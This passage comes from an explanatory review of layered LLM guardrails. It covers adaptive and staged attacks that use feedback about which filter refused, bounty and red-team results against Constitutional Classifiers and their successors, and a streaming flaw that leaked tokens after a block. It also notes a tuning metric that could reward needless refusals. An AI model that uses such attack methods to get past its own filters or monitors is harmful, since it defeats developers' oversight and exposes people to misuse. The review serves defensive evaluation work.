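This loss barely changed accuracy. An annotator examined 50 of the withheld memories and found reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the user's question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in just three cases. The reranker received each memory without the question or the conversation the memory came from, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both.

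With all four defences, accuracy was 4.7 points higher than with none. Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because blocking a single turn changes what the agent stores afterwards. Even the defences that never blocked anything shifted accuracy in one conversation by as much as nine points. With that much noise, the test could also have missed a real loss of a point or two.

### Tuning the settings automatically

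A developer who stacks several layers, each with its own settings, has many combinations to choose from. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used software to choose one for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Four safety instructions, each switched on or off, and three filter modes gave 48 combinations. Abdulkadir tested them all on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts, then used Optuna, a standard optimisation tool, to search the same combinations.

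Optuna tried 24 combinations on ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on the full sets. This took roughly an eighth as long as the complete search and gave results about as good as its best. Abdulkadir says it needed about a tenth of the evaluations, but including the retests it used 1,470 prompts instead of 7,200, or about a fifth.

The test shows that the search is fast, but not that it finds a good balance for users. Its "benign" measure counts harmless prompts whose answers a classifier flagged as harmful, rather than harmless prompts that the system refused. Minimising this number does not discourage unnecessary refusals and may even encourage them.

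The attack scores are doubtful too, because the same classifier served as both filter and judge. In the "mild" mode, the filter substituted a refusal for every answer with a harm score of 0.5 or more, but the classifier still counted 90% of jailbreaks as successful. It read the prompt along with the answer, so it may have been flagging refusals because of the prompts. The "strict" mode replaced only answers scoring 0.8 or more, so it was more permissive than "mild".

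Even with sound measurements, the developer has to decide how many false positives to accept for each attack stopped. Maple and colleagues chose judges that would miss few harmful answers, accepting that these would wrongly flag many safe ones. That is less of a problem in a benchmark that compares systems than in a guardrail that refuses people. Abdulkadir's formula gave each attack success rate four times the weight of the benign measure. If that measure were the FPR, a one-point cut in one of the attack rates would offset up to four more points of false positives. With 100 attacks of that kind in a million requests, the guardrail could block up to 40,000 more harmless requests to stop one more attack.

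## What happens when attackers adapt to the whole stack

Anyone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. The last premise of the argument for stacking, that attackers don't adjust to the defences they meet, is therefore false if taken literally. A developer needs to know how much of the measured protection is left once attackers adjust.

### Three degrees of adaptation

Researchers allow their test attackers very different amounts of freedom, so a low attack success rate (ASR) can mean different things.

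| The attacker adjusts to | Example | What a low ASR shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The 1,000 fixed JailbreakHub prompts in Wang and colleagues' benchmark | The defence stops these prompts |
| One layer | The genetic search that Alotaibi and colleagues ran against each defence around Vicuna | That layer resists that search |
| The assembled stack | The same search against all seven defences together | The stack resists that search |

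Some attacks adapt to the target model but not to the guardrail. The GCG suffixes in Wang and colleagues' benchmark were optimised against the target, so they tested the guardrail with a fixed set of prompts.

A stack that blocks every prompt in a fixed test set may still be insecure. If it blocks all of 1,000 prompts, its true miss rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for prompts from the same source. Attackers keep the prompts that work and drop the rest, so this estimate doesn't apply to their prompts.

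Protection can fall sharply when the attack changes. When a guard model was protecting Vicuna, a different attack raised the attack success rate against the guard from 3% to 19%. Three agent stacks that had stopped nearly every fixed injection let through 8% to 11% of tailored ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers proposing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

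### Why feedback matters

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from failure, but feedback can raise it much more. If three layers each independently let through one prompt in 100, a random prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three.

If the attacker can tell which layer blocked each prompt, and can get past one layer without undoing their progress on another, the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. At about 100 attempts per layer, a stack of three layers takes about 300. A combination lock has the same weakness if it clicks whenever one wheel is in the right place.

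Real layers are seldom this easy to separate. A change that gets a prompt past one filter may trigger another, or make the request unintelligible to the target model. Only an attack on the complete stack can show how much of the multiplicative protection remains.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack adapted to the whole stack. The team, from the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built stacks from open models, each with an input filter, a safety-trained target and an output filter. They first tried three existing attacks, which many of the open guard models often failed to detect. Google's ShieldGemma did best among the models designed as guards, but the best classifier overall was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model given only instructions and a few examples.

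Gemma 2 blocked almost everything except persuasively reworded requests from StrongREJECT, a test set with many dual-use questions that are easy to disguise as harmless. Persuasive rewording never succeeded on ClearHarm, a test set about catastrophic misuse. However, an attack designed to get past the layers in stages succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests against the same stack.

The staged attack did worse than the persuasive one against the target model alone, so testing on an undefended model would have ranked the two in the wrong order for the stack. The same caution applies to CASCADE, because Luo and Han chose its five attacks by testing on an undefended model.

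The 71% success rate depends on the attacker knowing which layer blocked each failed attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on one stack and used it on another that they couldn't observe, 33% of requests succeeded. The filters were also much smaller than a large company's probably are, and lacked the extensive training Anthropic gives its own. But the team let the filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could accept.

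McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to give every refusal the same form and the same delay, whichever layer caused it. They also recommend keeping the models used as filters separate from models the public can use, and testing the whole system with attacks designed for several layers.

To hide the source of a refusal, a company would have to delay the input filter's refusals and check each answer in full before showing any of it, because an answer cut off halfway shows the user where the block happened. This would also make it harder for honest users to work out why they had been refused.

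### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours attacking its own stack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the guardrails, which target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a written policy, or constitution, that lists content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as high-school chemistry.

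A language model that lacks the usual refusal training writes prompts and answers for each item in the policy. Models then translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks and write new attacks. The data also include harmless text on the same subjects, so a classifier can't score well by blocking everything about chemistry. The developers can cover a new danger by editing the policy and generating new data.

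The stack consists of an input classifier, the safety-trained target model and an output classifier. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful and can stop the answer partway. This lets the chatbot display text as it writes, without waiting for a final check. The team also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to get around the output classifier.

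A bounty programme offered testers up to $15,000 for a single universal jailbreak that would make a prototype answer ten dangerous questions. The team invited 405 people and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and nine answered more than six at that level. When an answer had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

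The prototype resisted thousands of hours of attack, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, a false positive rate that would have made it useless as a product.

One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak until the team found a software error. The output classifier had flagged the text, but the system kept sending up to 128 more tokens to the user. Testing the classifiers separately from the software that runs them would not have revealed this error.

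Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts to see what each layer added. The ASR was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with safety training. Adding the input classifier to the safety-trained model reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The ASR was low even without safety training because testers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters.

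The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks that the input classifier had let through. GuardrailAgent's output stage caught only 16% of the attacks its input stage missed. The difference is some evidence that training two layers to cover each other's weaknesses can help, though the two tests used very different attacks.

The team then trained cheaper classifiers on a policy about chemical weapons and tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts. These attempts used methods left out of the training data, including some designed to beat classifiers. The attack success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

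People had attacked only the prototype, which refused too much, while the usable version had faced only automated tests. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model guarded by such classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Over five days, participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Testers had spent a similar amount of time on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, although the questions were different.

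### The 2026 successor

In further tests of the 2025 design, Cunningham and colleagues found that an exchange that was harmful as a whole could get past both classifiers, because the input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer. They replaced the two with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt while the target model is still generating it.

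This took more compute to run, so they next put a less demanding classifier in front of it to select exchanges for closer checking. In the final version, a linear probe on the target's internal state sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides whether to block based on a weighted average of the two scores. This resembles the second-check rule from the last section and has a similar weakness, because an attack that the probe scores as safe never reaches the second classifier.

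Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if it let them get answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives the computation used as a percentage of the older design's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Production requests refused |
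|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newer designs look better, but the vulnerability counts are small. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. A gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. The target models also differed, as did some of the questions and the payment rules.

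The single exchange classifier did better than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so adding layers does not always make a system safer. The information available to each layer also matters. However, the new classifier used a larger model to read answers, which may account for part of the improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture. The saving in compute is much clearer, with the final system using about a twenty-ninth as much as the older design.

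Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but one may still exist. The bounty testers also found none for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Universal jailbreaks now take hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own testers attack commercial models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

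The improvement is limited to certain subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A stack can therefore resist many kinds of attack on one subject and still be weak on others. The speaker attributes the progress to developers' effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable.

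Recent models can still be jailbroken. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the work of finding jailbreaks, hours of expert work will become a poorer measure of how difficult an attack is.

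OpenAI's latest release shows why developers need to test individual layers as well as the whole stack. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside team asked several versions of the same model for help with evading biological screening. The model refused every time with all the production safeguards on, but an early version with the separate classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike previous models tested the same way.

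A test of the complete stack would have missed the loss of the model's own refusals, because the classifiers still blocked the requests. An attacker who got past the classifiers would then have faced a model that refused almost nothing. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Perfect scores on these benchmark requests don't show how well either version would withstand an adaptive attack.

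OpenAI had also found that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were easier to jailbreak in some respects. According to the system card, its published safety report, the company saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the problem as only partly mitigated. A stack's earlier test results may no longer apply once the target model changes.

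### Does a stack have to be unbreakable?

Supporters of stacking can accept all of this and still argue that a stack only has to make attacks take a lot of time and effort. While an attacker searches for a way through, the company can notice the failed attempts, ban the account and fix the weakness.

Anthropic's tests support this reply. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so 30 hours at that pace would mean about 3,400 attempts. That would give a monitor many chances to detect the attack. Most people who want dangerous information are also less skilled and less persistent than paid testers.

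Getting past the guardrails can make the model's answers worse, too. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 hard multiple-choice science questions in the formats that two of the attacks require. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one format and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would have scored about 25%. The large gap between the two formats suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

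Sharma and colleagues also argue that an attacker is unlikely to get detailed answers for every step of a long project. If a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes the steps are independent. It also understates the attacker's chance if they can retry a failed step or find the missing information elsewhere.

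Account bans work best against someone who fails many times in a short period. Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 50 harmless requests a day will trigger about nine false alarms a year, so a company can't ban people after a handful of flags. Some users, such as chemists, may also trigger several false alarms close together. And an attacker can develop the attack on another system first, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they reached a 33% success rate, and so avoid most of the failures the company would see.

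The value of the delay depends on how quickly the company fixes the weakness. If an attack takes 30 hours to find and stops working after a week, the attacker has to spend 30 hours every week to keep access. The same 30 hours gives the attacker six months of access if the fix takes that long. Universal jailbreaks make the delay less valuable still, because one skilled person can find a method and thousands of others can copy it. When people can download a model and run it themselves, the company has no accounts to ban, and users can remove the guardrails.

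Fast updating can't undo a disaster that needs only one successful answer, so the effort an attack takes has to be judged against the harm it could do. Anthropic has applied this reasoning to its own releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the essay as saying that the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found fell short of the standard it thinks more capable models require. A stack that takes 30 hours to break may be adequate for one model but not for a more capable one, which can give an attacker more dangerous help.
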